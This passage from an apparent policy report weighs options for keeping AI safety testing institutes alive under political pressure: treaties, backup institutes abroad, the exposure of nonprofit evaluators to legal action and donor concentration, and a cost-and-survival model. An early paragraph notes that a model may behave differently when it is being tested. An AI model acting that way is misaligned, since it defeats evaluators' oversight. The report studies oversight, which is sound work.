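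The IAEA has much of the protection described earlier, including a treaty, assessed contributions and its own inspectors. But its inspectors can work in a country only while that country lets them in, and Iran suspended cooperation with them in 2025. An AI agency would have the same problem with the United States, since most frontier developers are American. A treaty would ordinarily need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, and the administration has rejected international authority over AI.

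Inspection would also be harder for AI than for nuclear material, because a model, unlike uranium, can behave differently when it is being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AI oversight with nuclear inspection and argues that even full access to a model's weights and training records would not solve this problem.

A laboratory without the United States is more feasible. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was set up by treaty, and its members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income. A similar AI laboratory might include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and several EU countries. If ten members split a budget the size of UK AISI's equally, each would pay about £6.6 million a year, and losing one would cut the budget by 10%. The laboratory would pay the fixed costs of testing once instead of ten times. It could also pay staff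 more than UK AISI's salary limit allows, because many international organisations set their own pay scales and their staff often pay no national income tax.

The laboratory's main drawback is that a treaty among those countries would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over unreleased models, though it would protect the staff and their computers from any one of their governments. If the US request in September 2026 to withhold models from UK AISI had applied to this laboratory, it too would have had only released and open-weight models to test. The laboratory would also take time to build. CERN's founding treaty came into force almost three years after governments first agreed to plan CERN, and frontier models change greatly in three years.

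A smaller reform would be to name a successor institute in the testing agreements that developers already sign. An agreement with UK AISI, for example, could give Japan's or Canada's institute the same access if the British one closed. The network could keep the testing records and train the second team in advance. This would need no treaty, and a developer might accept it more readily than a new inspectorate. It would protect against Britain deciding to stop testing, but not against the United States ordering developers to stop sharing models abroad.

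## Where nonprofits and private evaluators locate, and who funds them

A nonprofit that tests AI models doesn't need a minister to renew its budget, and no election can replace its directors. But it needs donors, and its charitable status and right to hire foreign staff depend on the law of its home country. Moving abroad can reduce the legal risk, but moving helps much less if the same few American foundations still fund the nonprofit.

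### How a government can hurt a nonprofit

An American charity pays no income tax on donations, and its donors can deduct their gifts. For a donor in the top federal bracket, the deduction cuts the cost of giving $1 million to about $650,000. If the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revoked a group's charitable status, the same gift would cost that donor about 54% more. Foundations could still give, but they would have to supervise how the group spent each grant. The group could challenge the decision in court, though nervous donors might stop giving before the court ruled.

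An investigation can harm a small group even if it finds nothing, because the group has to pay lawyers and spend staff time collecting documents. Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the American press, had run up about $15 million in legal fees by July 2025, largely because of lawsuits by Elon Musk's X and investigations by Republican officials. The FTC had also demanded its records. A federal judge blocked that demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech, but by then Media Matters had laid off staff.

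Limits on foreign money are a bigger danger to AI safety groups outside the United States, because much of the money for AI safety is American. In 2017, Hungary passed a law that made groups with foreign donors register and label themselves as foreign-funded. The EU's top court ruled against it in 2020. A similar law in Britain or France would affect a local evaluator that depends on American grants far more than it would affect METR in California.

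Losing government contracts matters mainly to evaluators that sell services to public bodies. METR relies on donations, so such losses would affect it little.

### Actions against American groups

The FTC's investigation of METR is the most direct federal action so far against an AI safety group. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the agency had opened the investigation earlier in the year and would probably demand information within weeks. The investigation also covers OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, so it is not simply an attack on the safety movement. METR may have a good defence, because the FTC's authority over charities is limited.

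The best-documented case involves a company instead of a government. In August 2025 OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, a nonprofit that supported California's SB 53, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin (Krietzberg 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). The Midas Project, a group critical of OpenAI, received a nearly identical demand that covered its communications with journalists (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the subpoenas were a normal part of the company's lawsuit with Musk, whom Encode had supported in court.

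OpenAI's subpoenas were a heavy burden for small groups. Encode had three full-time staff, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his working life in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover the group after reading about the case, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. Without insurance, a group may be unable to rent an office or recruit directors.

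The IRS has been more active against other parts of the left. In September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump ordered the agency to make sure no tax-exempt group financed political violence. Mondaq's *Knock-Knock*, by a former IRS fraud counsel, notes that the attorney general's directive implementing the order broadened key definitions, and advises all charities to prepare for an inquiry. The IRS's criminal unit opened at least four investigations and referred at least four tax-exempt groups for audits between March and July 2026, according to a New York Times report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Internal Memo Reveals What Trump's IRS Has Been Doing To Left-Wing Groups* (2026). The underlying IRS memo does not name the targets. Officials also discussed a faster way to revoke groups' tax-exempt status if their leaders had been indicted, but IRS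 lawyers raised concerns and the agency has not adopted it.

No AI safety group appears to have lost its charitable status.

### Threats and requests

Much of the hostility has been verbal. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good, and its donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. Trump's adviser David Sacks calls the groups the movement supports a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, the attacks have also reached independent testers.

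A memo against the movement then circulated in the White House. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls it a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026) attributes it to a political adviser who does not work there. An official memo would be closer to a decision. The memo's main target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who denies belonging to the movement.

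Requests for investigations are a more serious warning than slogans. That month the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the IRS to investigate tax-exempt groups that oppose data centres. They alleged that China was using such groups to slow American AI (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*). The House Committee on Energy and Commerce also asked the FBI for evidence of foreign campaigns. Its *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries' Efforts* mentions, as background to the letter, "foreign-billionaire funding" that passes through American nonprofits.

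These letters concern data centres, but the same argument could easily extend to AI safety, because Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who co-founded Skype, is one of the largest donors to American AI safety groups. Smith had also shown that he would use his powers when his committee subpoenaed the People's Forum, a left-wing activist group in New York, in July for its contracts with foreign entities and information about its donors (Sundaram, 2026, *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*).

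Republican committee chairmen will lose their subpoena power when Democrats take over the House in January 2027. Trump's appointees will still run the IRS and the FTC, so the threat from those agencies will probably last longer.

Not all Republicans are hostile to the evaluators. Senator Josh Hawley relied on METR's report about the attack on Hugging Face when he opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. An evaluator whose findings are useful to both parties is harder to attack as partisan, and this may protect METR better than being based abroad would.

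### Why evaluators are where they are

Few evaluators have publicly explained why they chose their city, so their work is often the best evidence of their reasons. For METR, the obvious reason is proximity to developers, since it is in Berkeley, across the bay from OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another Berkeley nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Proximity will matter more if developers let more outside evaluators work in their offices.

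FAR.AI, which researches how to make AI systems robust and runs workshops for the field, also has its office in Berkeley. Its job advertisements have offered remote work in most countries, with staff abroad employed through a local payroll company or as contractors. This lets FAR.AI hire people who don't want to move to California, but it does not give the organisation a legal entity in another country.

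Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers, started in London in 2023, when the British government was assembling its Taskforce. The Taskforce soon made Apollo a partner. London also has Google DeepMind's headquarters and many researchers. Apollo has since worked with OpenAI to study deception in OpenAI's models, so an evaluator abroad can work closely with a Californian developer as long as the developer and the US government allow it.

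LawZero comes closest to giving a political reason for its location. Yoshua Bengio launched it in Montreal in June 2025 to design AI systems that are safe by construction. LawZero said in its launch announcement that it was a nonprofit so that market and government pressures would not compromise its work, but that explains its legal form, not its location. A simpler explanation for the location is that Bengio is a professor in Montreal and Mila, which he founded, incubated the group.

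SaferAI, in Paris, rates companies' risk management and helps write the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Experts usually join Europe's standards committees through their own country's standards body, so a French group can take part in a way that a Californian one can't. In this case politics did matter, because EU regulation gave the group a reason to locate in Europe.

None of these locations looks like a hedge against a hostile government. But all five groups chose them before the attacks of September 2026, so the record can't show how they would respond to a more serious threat. A politically motivated move would also take many months to arrange.

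An example of a nonprofit that moved because of politics has to come from outside AI safety. The RISC-V Foundation, which maintains a free standard for designing chips, moved its registration from Delaware to Switzerland in 2020. No government had acted against it, but its foreign members worried that US trade restrictions might cut them off. The move reassured them, and work on the standard continued much as before. But in 2023 members of Congress urged the US government to restrict Americans' work on RISC-V with China, which it could do wherever the foundation was registered.

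### What each kind of move protects

An evaluator can open a second office, found a sister charity abroad or relocate completely.

| Form | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Second office | Local contacts and staff; a place to work if the first office closes | The whole organisation, because both offices usually belong to one legal entity |
| Sister charity with its own board | Its own money, contracts and charitable status | Shared donors, staff and reputation |
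| Full relocation | Legal status, which no longer depends on the old home country | Staff who stay behind; access to developers; donors' own legal position |

A second office is the weakest protection because legal action against the parent usually affects it too. If a court froze an American charity's bank accounts, its London branch could not pay its staff. An American court can also order the charity to produce documents it controls, even if they are on a British server.

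A sister charity is safer if it is independent of its American parent. If the parent appoints most of the charity's directors, a judge may decide that the parent controls the charity's documents. But a charity that shares no directors or managers with the parent may drift towards different work. The founders also have to pay for two sets of accounts and two boards, although this costs far less than duplicating a team of evaluators.

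Relocating in a hurry is hard. A charity's assets must stay dedicated to charitable purposes, so its directors can't simply take the money abroad. A charity incorporated in California must notify the state's attorney general at least 20 days before it transfers substantially all its assets. Staff would need visas, and some would refuse to leave. It would be much easier to register a sister charity abroad while relations with the government are good, and to give it copies of the parent's testing tools and enough money to hire a few people.

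None of these forms guarantees access to unreleased models. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on foreign access could have stopped even METR's foreign employees in Berkeley from testing Anthropic's models, though American citizens had an advantage if they stayed in the United States.

### The same few donors

Groups in three countries depend partly on one American funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), which has helped pay for Apollo in London, FAR.AI in Berkeley and LawZero in Montreal. Coefficient Giving is based in San Francisco and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. LawZero raised about $30 million at its launch, and its other donors included Jaan Tallinn; the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded; and Schmidt Sciences, the charity of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his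 wife.

A shared donor exposes groups in different countries to the same risk. If five groups would all close without the same donor, and that donor had a 5% chance of withdrawing within a decade, the chance of losing all five in that time would be at least 5%. If each group instead had an independent 20% chance of failing over the decade, the chance of losing all five would be about 0.03%.

That example is too pessimistic for a group that gets only a third of its income from the donor, since it could shrink and carry on. Reliable figures for such shares are scarce. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account in a conservative student paper, describes the Forecasting Research Institute as majority-funded by Coefficient Giving. It also lists the Future of Life Institute and another fund linked to Tallinn among Encode's supporters.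 These individual cases don't provide an estimate for the whole field.

METR recently announced $71 million of new funding commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. That is roughly four-fifths of what UK AISI spends in a year. Protos doubles the figure to get an annual rate of $142 million, which is probably misleading because the commitments may cover several years and METR may not raise as much again.

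Protos also relays a claim by the Substack writer Kevin Bass that METR cannot judge Anthropic fairly because some of Moskovitz's charitable money is invested in the company. Protos did not check the claim. METR refuses payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for testing. Moskovitz says all his Anthropic shares are in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving says the shares did not go to his organisation.

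Even if it biases nobody's judgement, the investment could tie an evaluator's income to the fortunes of a company it tests. Forbes valued the donated stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that it was no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth $7.7 billion. By comparison, Good Ventures, the couple's main foundation, reported assets of $10.1 billion in its latest available tax filing. A crash in AI company shares could therefore reduce grants to safety groups in several countries at once.

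The field lost a major donor in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable fund, which had committed more than $160 million in its first few months. Longview Philanthropy, in London, had received $17.9 million from the fund, according to the Stanford Review. Effective Ventures, which ran several projects linked to effective altruism, had separate British and American charities. FTX's bankruptcy managers pursued both, and they agreed to repay about $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Having charities in two countries did not protect Effective Ventures, because both had taken money from the same donor.

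A political shock could also affect donors. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have raised the tax on investment income for the largest foundations from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate removed the increase. If Good Ventures earned 5% a year on its $10.1 billion, the higher rate would have cost it about $43 million more a year. Federal prosecutors could also investigate donors. After Kirk's murder, a senior Justice Department official told US attorneys to draw up plans to investigate George Soros's Open Society Foundations, according to Freedom Bunker. The foundations denied funding terrorism. A similar investigation of Coefficient Giving could delay grants to London and Montreal even if it never led to charges.

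The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger source of money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI foundation has other nonprofits on edge* explains that the law does not require it to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. If it gave 0.1% of $130 billion to AI safety each year, that would be $130 million annually. However, all but one of its directors also sit on the board of OpenAI's business. Groups that relied on the foundation would depend less on Moskovitz's fortunes, but they would be more exposed to a company they might need to criticise.

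### A fund with mixed backers

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs, has a wider range of funders. It pays for research on making advanced AI systems act as their designers intend. By February 2026 it had more than £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average grant is therefore at most about £450,000, or less if some of the money was for the second round planned for that summer. Researchers can also get advice from the institute's scientists and access to computing power.

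The fund's public backers include two British research agencies and Australia's AI safety institute. Its corporate backers are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and it has several private donors, such as Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient Giving is not on the published list of backers. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, so the fund could keep most of its money if OpenAI withdrew.

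The mix also has drawbacks. Developers help pay for research that may reflect badly on their own products, although public money and outside advisers make it harder for one company to steer the work. The advisers come from a small circle. They include Bengio and Zico Kolter, a professor who has also served on the OpenAI Foundation's board, as well as the head of Redwood Research and a scientist at Google DeepMind. Schmidt Sciences also supports LawZero, so the two sources of funding overlap.

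The project is also more exposed to British politics than one would expect from its list of backers. If a minister closed UK AISI, researchers in eight countries might finish the work they had already been paid for, but the other backers would have to find someone else to choose the next projects and distribute the money. The project also funds research rather than evaluators' running costs, so it could not replace METR's or Apollo's donors without changing its purpose. Public funders in Canada or Australia could reduce both problems by agreeing in advance to take over the grants and by paying part of an independent evaluator's core budget.

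## How many institutions, and of what kind

Correlated political risk limits the protection an extra institute gives, and fixed costs limit the testing a shared budget can buy. A simple model combines the two to show how many institutes are worth having. The answer depends heavily on the value of having at least one public tester left, which nobody has measured.

### A model of cost and survival

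Suppose a group of governments spends 100 units on testing over a decade and divides the money equally among n institutes. Each institute has fixed costs of 20 and spends the rest on tests, so together they produce a useful output of 100 − 20n if they all survive. Each fails with probability 0.2, as in the earlier examples, and an institute that fails produces nothing. Expected output is therefore

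0.8 × (100 − 20n) = 80 − 16n

The number of tests is 64 with one institute, 48 with two, 32 with three and 16 with four, whatever the correlation. Governments that cared only about the number of tests would therefore choose one institute.

Spreading the money is worthwhile only if keeping at least one institute open has a value of its own, K, beyond the value of the tests. It probably does, because governments would otherwise have to rely on developers' own safety research, which the UK government pointed out in 2023 follows no common standard of quality.

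Let P(n) be the probability that all n institutes fail. Adding the nth institute costs 16 units of expected output, so it is worth having if

K > 16 / [P(n − 1) − P(n)]

The table applies this to the joint failure probabilities derived earlier.

| Institute added | Independent failures | Shock that closes each with probability 0.7 | Shock that closes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | K above 100 | 164 | 340 |
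| Third | 500 | 477 | 5,780 |
| Fourth | 2,500 | 766 | about 98,000 |

A single institute that survives the decade produces 80 units. Under the milder shock, a second institute is worth its cost if having a survivor is worth at least about twice that output. The threshold is six times that output for a third institute and almost ten times for a fourth.

Moderate correlation makes a second institute harder to justify but a fourth much easier. If failures are independent, three institutes reduce the risk of losing everything to 0.008, so a fourth can remove very little. Under the milder shock, three institutes leave a risk of 0.069, and a fourth removes 0.021. A group of governments that put K at 1,000 would want three institutes in the first case and four in the second. Evidence that democracies' politics are moderately correlated is therefore not in itself a reason to build fewer institutes.

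If a shock could close every institute, a second one may still be worth having to protect against local failures, but a third is nearly worthless. Governments that expect such a shock should look for a kind of institution it would not affect.

For the second institute, the condition reduces to a short formula, where F is the fixed cost, p the probability of failure and r the correlation:

K > F / [p(1 − r)]

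Halving the fixed cost halves the threshold. If r is between 0.05 and 0.23, the range that correlated elections alone would suggest, the threshold is between 105 and 130, only slightly higher than if failures were independent.

We can also express K in money. If 100 units stand for ten years of UK AISI's budget, or about £660 million, a K of 164 is about £1.1 billion. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but argues that this depends on public trust. If losing the last public tester put 0.3% of that gain at risk, a second institute would pay for itself. But £400 billion is an upper estimate, and nobody knows how much public trust depends on government testing.

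### Changing the assumptions

Closures of other public bodies provide a rough check on the failure probability of 0.2. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) covers more than 400 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 closed. That is about 4% a year, or 33% over a decade. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) covers 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 closed. These figures imply about 7% a year, or 53% over a decade.

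Both rates overstate the loss of capacity, because they include mergers and replacements. Lewis notes that other agencies almost always take over a closed agency's work. But neither study would count the US centre's silence as a failure. If p were 0.33 and r stayed at 0.39, the threshold for a second institute would fall from 164 to about 100, because a backup is worth more when institutes fail more often.

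The risk of closure also changes with age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs, so the risk does not fall steadily as the agency gets older. Most AI safety institutes date from 2023 and 2024 and may face their highest risk of closure at the same time. A backup founded later would face it at a different time.

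A budget crisis, by contrast, might not threaten all the institutes at once. Carpenter and Lewis found that US agencies were less likely to close when money was tight, perhaps because closing an agency has costs of its own. Greasley and Hanretty found that high government debt generally made closures more likely in Britain, although the effect varied with an agency's age.

Dividing the budget unequally doesn't change expected output. After fixed costs of 20 units each, institutes with budgets of 75 and 25 units have useful outputs of 55 and 5, the same total as two institutes that each produce 30. But if a survivor must produce at least 10 to be worth K, the smaller institute provides no protection. Four equal institutes wouldn't provide any either, because each would produce only 5. So even a very high K doesn't justify dividing the budget among institutes too small to produce 10.

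Small institutes are not necessarily easier to close. *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) reports that recent research found budget size had very little effect on agency survival, and argues that perceived size matters more. Staff numbers strongly predicted survival among international organisations, but national agencies may differ.

Basis risk raises the threshold for a second institute. If the backup can do the lost institute's work only half the time, the threshold doubles from 164 to 328. The earlier guess for access to unreleased American models after the loss of the US centre was 0.3, which gives a threshold of 547.

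Competition for staff also increases the expected output lost by adding a second institute. Suppose a third of the second institute's useful output comes from people it hired away from the first, so that total useful output is 50 instead of 60. Adding the second institute then reduces expected output by 24 units and requires a K of 246. If, in addition, the backup can do the work only half the time, the required K doubles to 492.

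### One large institute and a warm standby

A warm standby is a small body that a government keeps running so that it can expand quickly if a larger one fails. It keeps a few experts, agreements with developers and working copies of the tests, but does little routine testing, so it avoids some of the fixed costs of a full institute.

Suppose a standby costs 8 units, leaving 92 for the main institute. Expected output falls from 64 to about 58, a loss of 6.4 instead of 16. Suppose also that a surviving standby has a 0.6 chance of growing fast enough to take over. Under the milder shock, the standby is then worth having if K is above 109. A full second institute is the better choice if K is above 246, because it removes more of the risk.

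These results depend heavily on the 0.6 chance that the standby would expand. If the chance were 0.3, the standby would need a K of 219, and a full second institute would be better value. The chance may be lowest when the standby is most needed, since a common shock that closed the main institute would also make the standby's government reluctant to spend more. A standby would have a head start on Britain's Taskforce, which needed about four months to assemble its first evaluators, but it might not have the political support the Taskforce had.

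Governments could make a standby institute more likely to succeed if the main one fails by settling the details in advance. An agreement could set aside emergency money, speed up visas for staff from the failed institute and give the standby access to the same models. The standby would also need practice. It could run one full evaluation each year and compare its results with the main institute's, much as nuclear plants regularly start their emergency generators to check that they work. Canada's institute may have enough money for this role, but it has not yet shown that it can run the evaluations itself.

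### Specialised bodies that rely on each other

Two specialised institutes, with fewer expert teams to pay for, might each have fixed costs of only 12 units. Their expected output would be about 61, nearly as much as one general institute's. But if governments need both subjects covered, both institutes have to survive. The chance of that is 0.64 if their failures are independent, compared with 0.8 for one institute that covers everything.

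Correlation raises the chance that both specialists survive, to 0.70 under the milder shock and 0.75 under the shock that closes every institution, because their failures tend to happen together. Specialists that rely on each other should therefore be in places with similar politics, and copies meant to replace each other in places with different politics.

A committee of British MPs has proposed a pair of this kind, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. UK AISI would supply technical evidence to a new, separate regulator, which could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and prohibit a model's release. If UK AISI closed, the regulator would keep its powers but lose its main source of evidence. UK AISI would again have to rely on developers' cooperation if the regulator closed.

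The separation should still help UK AISI keep developers' trust, and the regulator could depend less on the institute by employing a few testers of its own. Specialist institutions in two countries could also depend less on each other if each kept a small team working on the other's subject as a backup.

### Protecting the institute at home

Governments could instead spend the money on making the first institute harder to close. Lewis estimates that agencies created by an act of Congress had a 0.10 to 0.15 greater chance of surviving 15 years than those created by executive action, and a 0.2 to 0.3 greater chance of surviving 50 years. If the yearly risk of closure were constant, the 15-year estimates imply that a statute would lower p, the chance of closure within a decade, from 0.2 to between 0.09 and 0.13. The US centre has no statute, so it belongs to the more vulnerable group.

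Agencies with some other legal protections lasted longer. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms lasted about one and a half times as long as similar agencies, though the evidence for this was weak. Agencies that bypassed the president's normal budget review lasted about four times as long, but there were only 39 of them. Agencies governed by a board lasted about half as long as those with a single head, unless they also had protections such as fixed terms.

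Lewis argues that Congress leaves these agencies alone because presidents cannot pull their policies far from what Congress wants. He had no direct measure of agencies' policies, so he could not test whether presidents are limited in this way. Agencies created by statute may also have had wider support from the start, although he allowed for the type of work they did and for whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency.

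The study also leaves out research institutions and does not count renaming as closure, so it would not have counted Lutnick's rewriting of the US centre's mandate as a failure. A useful AI statute would have to protect the centre's work as well as its existence.

In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that executive bodies and non-ministerial departments, which have no minister at their head, faced about 0.54 times the yearly risk of advisory bodies. That ratio would lower an institute's ten-year risk from p = 0.2 to about 0.11. The comparison is loose because the study did not cover units inside departments, such as UK AISI. The result also concerns the bodies' form rather than statutory protection as such, since a government can set up some executive bodies without legislation.

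Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that political turnover was one of the main causes of closure among American agencies, but Greasley and Hanretty found no such effect in Britain. They suggest that a party may spare its opponents' agencies in the hope that its opponents will later spare its own. But British closures were more common under right-wing governments, and their study covered a period of long single-party rule that may not return.

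Britain's Food Standards Agency shows how an agency can survive and still lose part of its job. Parliament passed the law creating the agency in 1999, after a series of food scares. According to press reports, the government elected in 2010 considered abolishing it. The agency survived but lost responsibility for labelling and for checking that food was what sellers claimed. When horse meat later turned up in beef ready meals, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes.

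A statute costs little money but needs political support, which British ministers have been slow to give. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The following month the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that his plans contained no new regulatory power and no timetable, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

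The table compares these options under the milder shock. It assumes that protection at home lowers p to 0.12 and shows the results if that protection costs either 2 units or as much as a second institute's fixed costs. Total value is expected output plus K times the chance of keeping K, which for the specialists is the chance that both survive.

| Arrangement | Expected output | Chance of keeping K | Total value if K = 100 | If K = 300 | If K = 800 |
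|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One institute | 64 | 0.80 | 144 | 304 | 704 |
| Two equal institutes | 48 | 0.90 | 138 | 317 | 766 |
| Three equal institutes | 32 | 0.93 | 125 | 311 | 777 |
| Four equal institutes | 16 | 0.95 | 111 | 302 | 778 |
| One large institute and a standby | 58 | 0.86 | 143 | 315 | 744 |
| Two specialists | 61 | 0.70 | 131 | 272 | 623 |
| One institute, protection costing 20 | 53 | 0.88 | 141 | 317 | 757 |
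| One institute, protection costing 2 | 69 | 0.88 | 157 | 333 | 773 |
| Protection costing 2, and a second institute abroad | 49 | 0.94 | 143 | 330 | 800 |

When protection at home requires few resources, it is the best choice at K = 100 and K = 300. It increases both expected output and the chance of survival, whereas every extra institute reduces output. If protection required 20 units, it would be about as good as a second institute at K = 300 and worse at higher values of K.

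The last row combines the two approaches, assuming that legal protection reduces the home institute's risk by the same proportion whether or not the common shock occurs. The second institute is then worth its cost only if K is above about 340, roughly twice the threshold without protection. A government that can get a strong statute passed should therefore do so first, and build a full backup abroad only if it puts a high value on at least one institute surviving. If the legislature will not pass such a statute, the case for a foreign backup is stronger.

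Home protection compares less favourably if a statute mainly stops ordinary reorganisations and fails to stop a determined government, as happened at the US Agency for International Development.

### Would a backup weaken the will to defend the original?

Insurance can make people less careful, an effect economists call moral hazard. Critics of jurisdictional hedging could argue that a backup abroad would likewise give ministers an excuse to cut the home institute and make its supporters less willing to fight for it.

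Even a small effect of this kind would matter. Suppose that having a second institute raises each one's chance of failing from 0.2 to 0.25. Under the milder shock, if r stays at 0.39, the threshold for the second institute rises from 164 to 296. If the chance of failing rises to 0.3 instead, the threshold is 787. If it rises above about 0.34, the chance of losing both institutes is greater than the original 0.2 chance of losing one.

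The institutes themselves might also become less careful. Social psychology suggests that people's effort depends partly on how reliable they think the other checkers are. Conte and Jacobs (1997) studied backup systems from this viewpoint, using an error-checking task, in *Redundant systems influences on performance*. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review* describes a model in which several lawmaking bodies each rely on the others to study a proposal. Sometimes none of them looks closely, and the result can be worse than with a single body.

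In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) uses a game-theory model to show that several agencies can likewise be less effective than one. Redundancy can still help politicians when the agencies' aims differ from their own, but it helps less if even one agency largely shares the politicians' aims. The model only partly fits AI safety institutes. In the model, politicians want a job done and worry that the agencies won't do it, whereas jurisdictional hedging is meant for cases where politicians no longer want the job done.

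Supporters of hedging can reply that a foreign institute is a poor reason to close one at home, because there is much work it could not take over. The foreign institute's published results can even help defend the home institute by giving legislators something to compare with their own government's claims.

The events of 2026 give the moral hazard objection little support. The reported explanations for the US centre's silence concern secrecy and control over the centre, not the existence of a British alternative. Britain also gave UK AISI extra money, whereas moral hazard would have led it to spend less. But this is one case, and moral hazard would be more likely in a small country that had never run a large institute.

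It may also stop governments from founding backups. If ten countries benefit equally from having a survivor, each receives a tenth of K. A government paying for the second institute alone would find it worthwhile only if K for the group were above 1,640, ten times the threshold if all ten governments shared the cost. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

Insurers limit moral hazard by making customers pay part of any loss. Governments could do something similar by sharing confidential test results only with partners that keep a minimum number of evaluators of their own. This would give ministers a reason to keep their own country's institute open. However, a strict rule would cut off a country that had just lost its institute and most needed its partners' results. A grace period of a year or two would let that country keep receiving them while it rebuilt.
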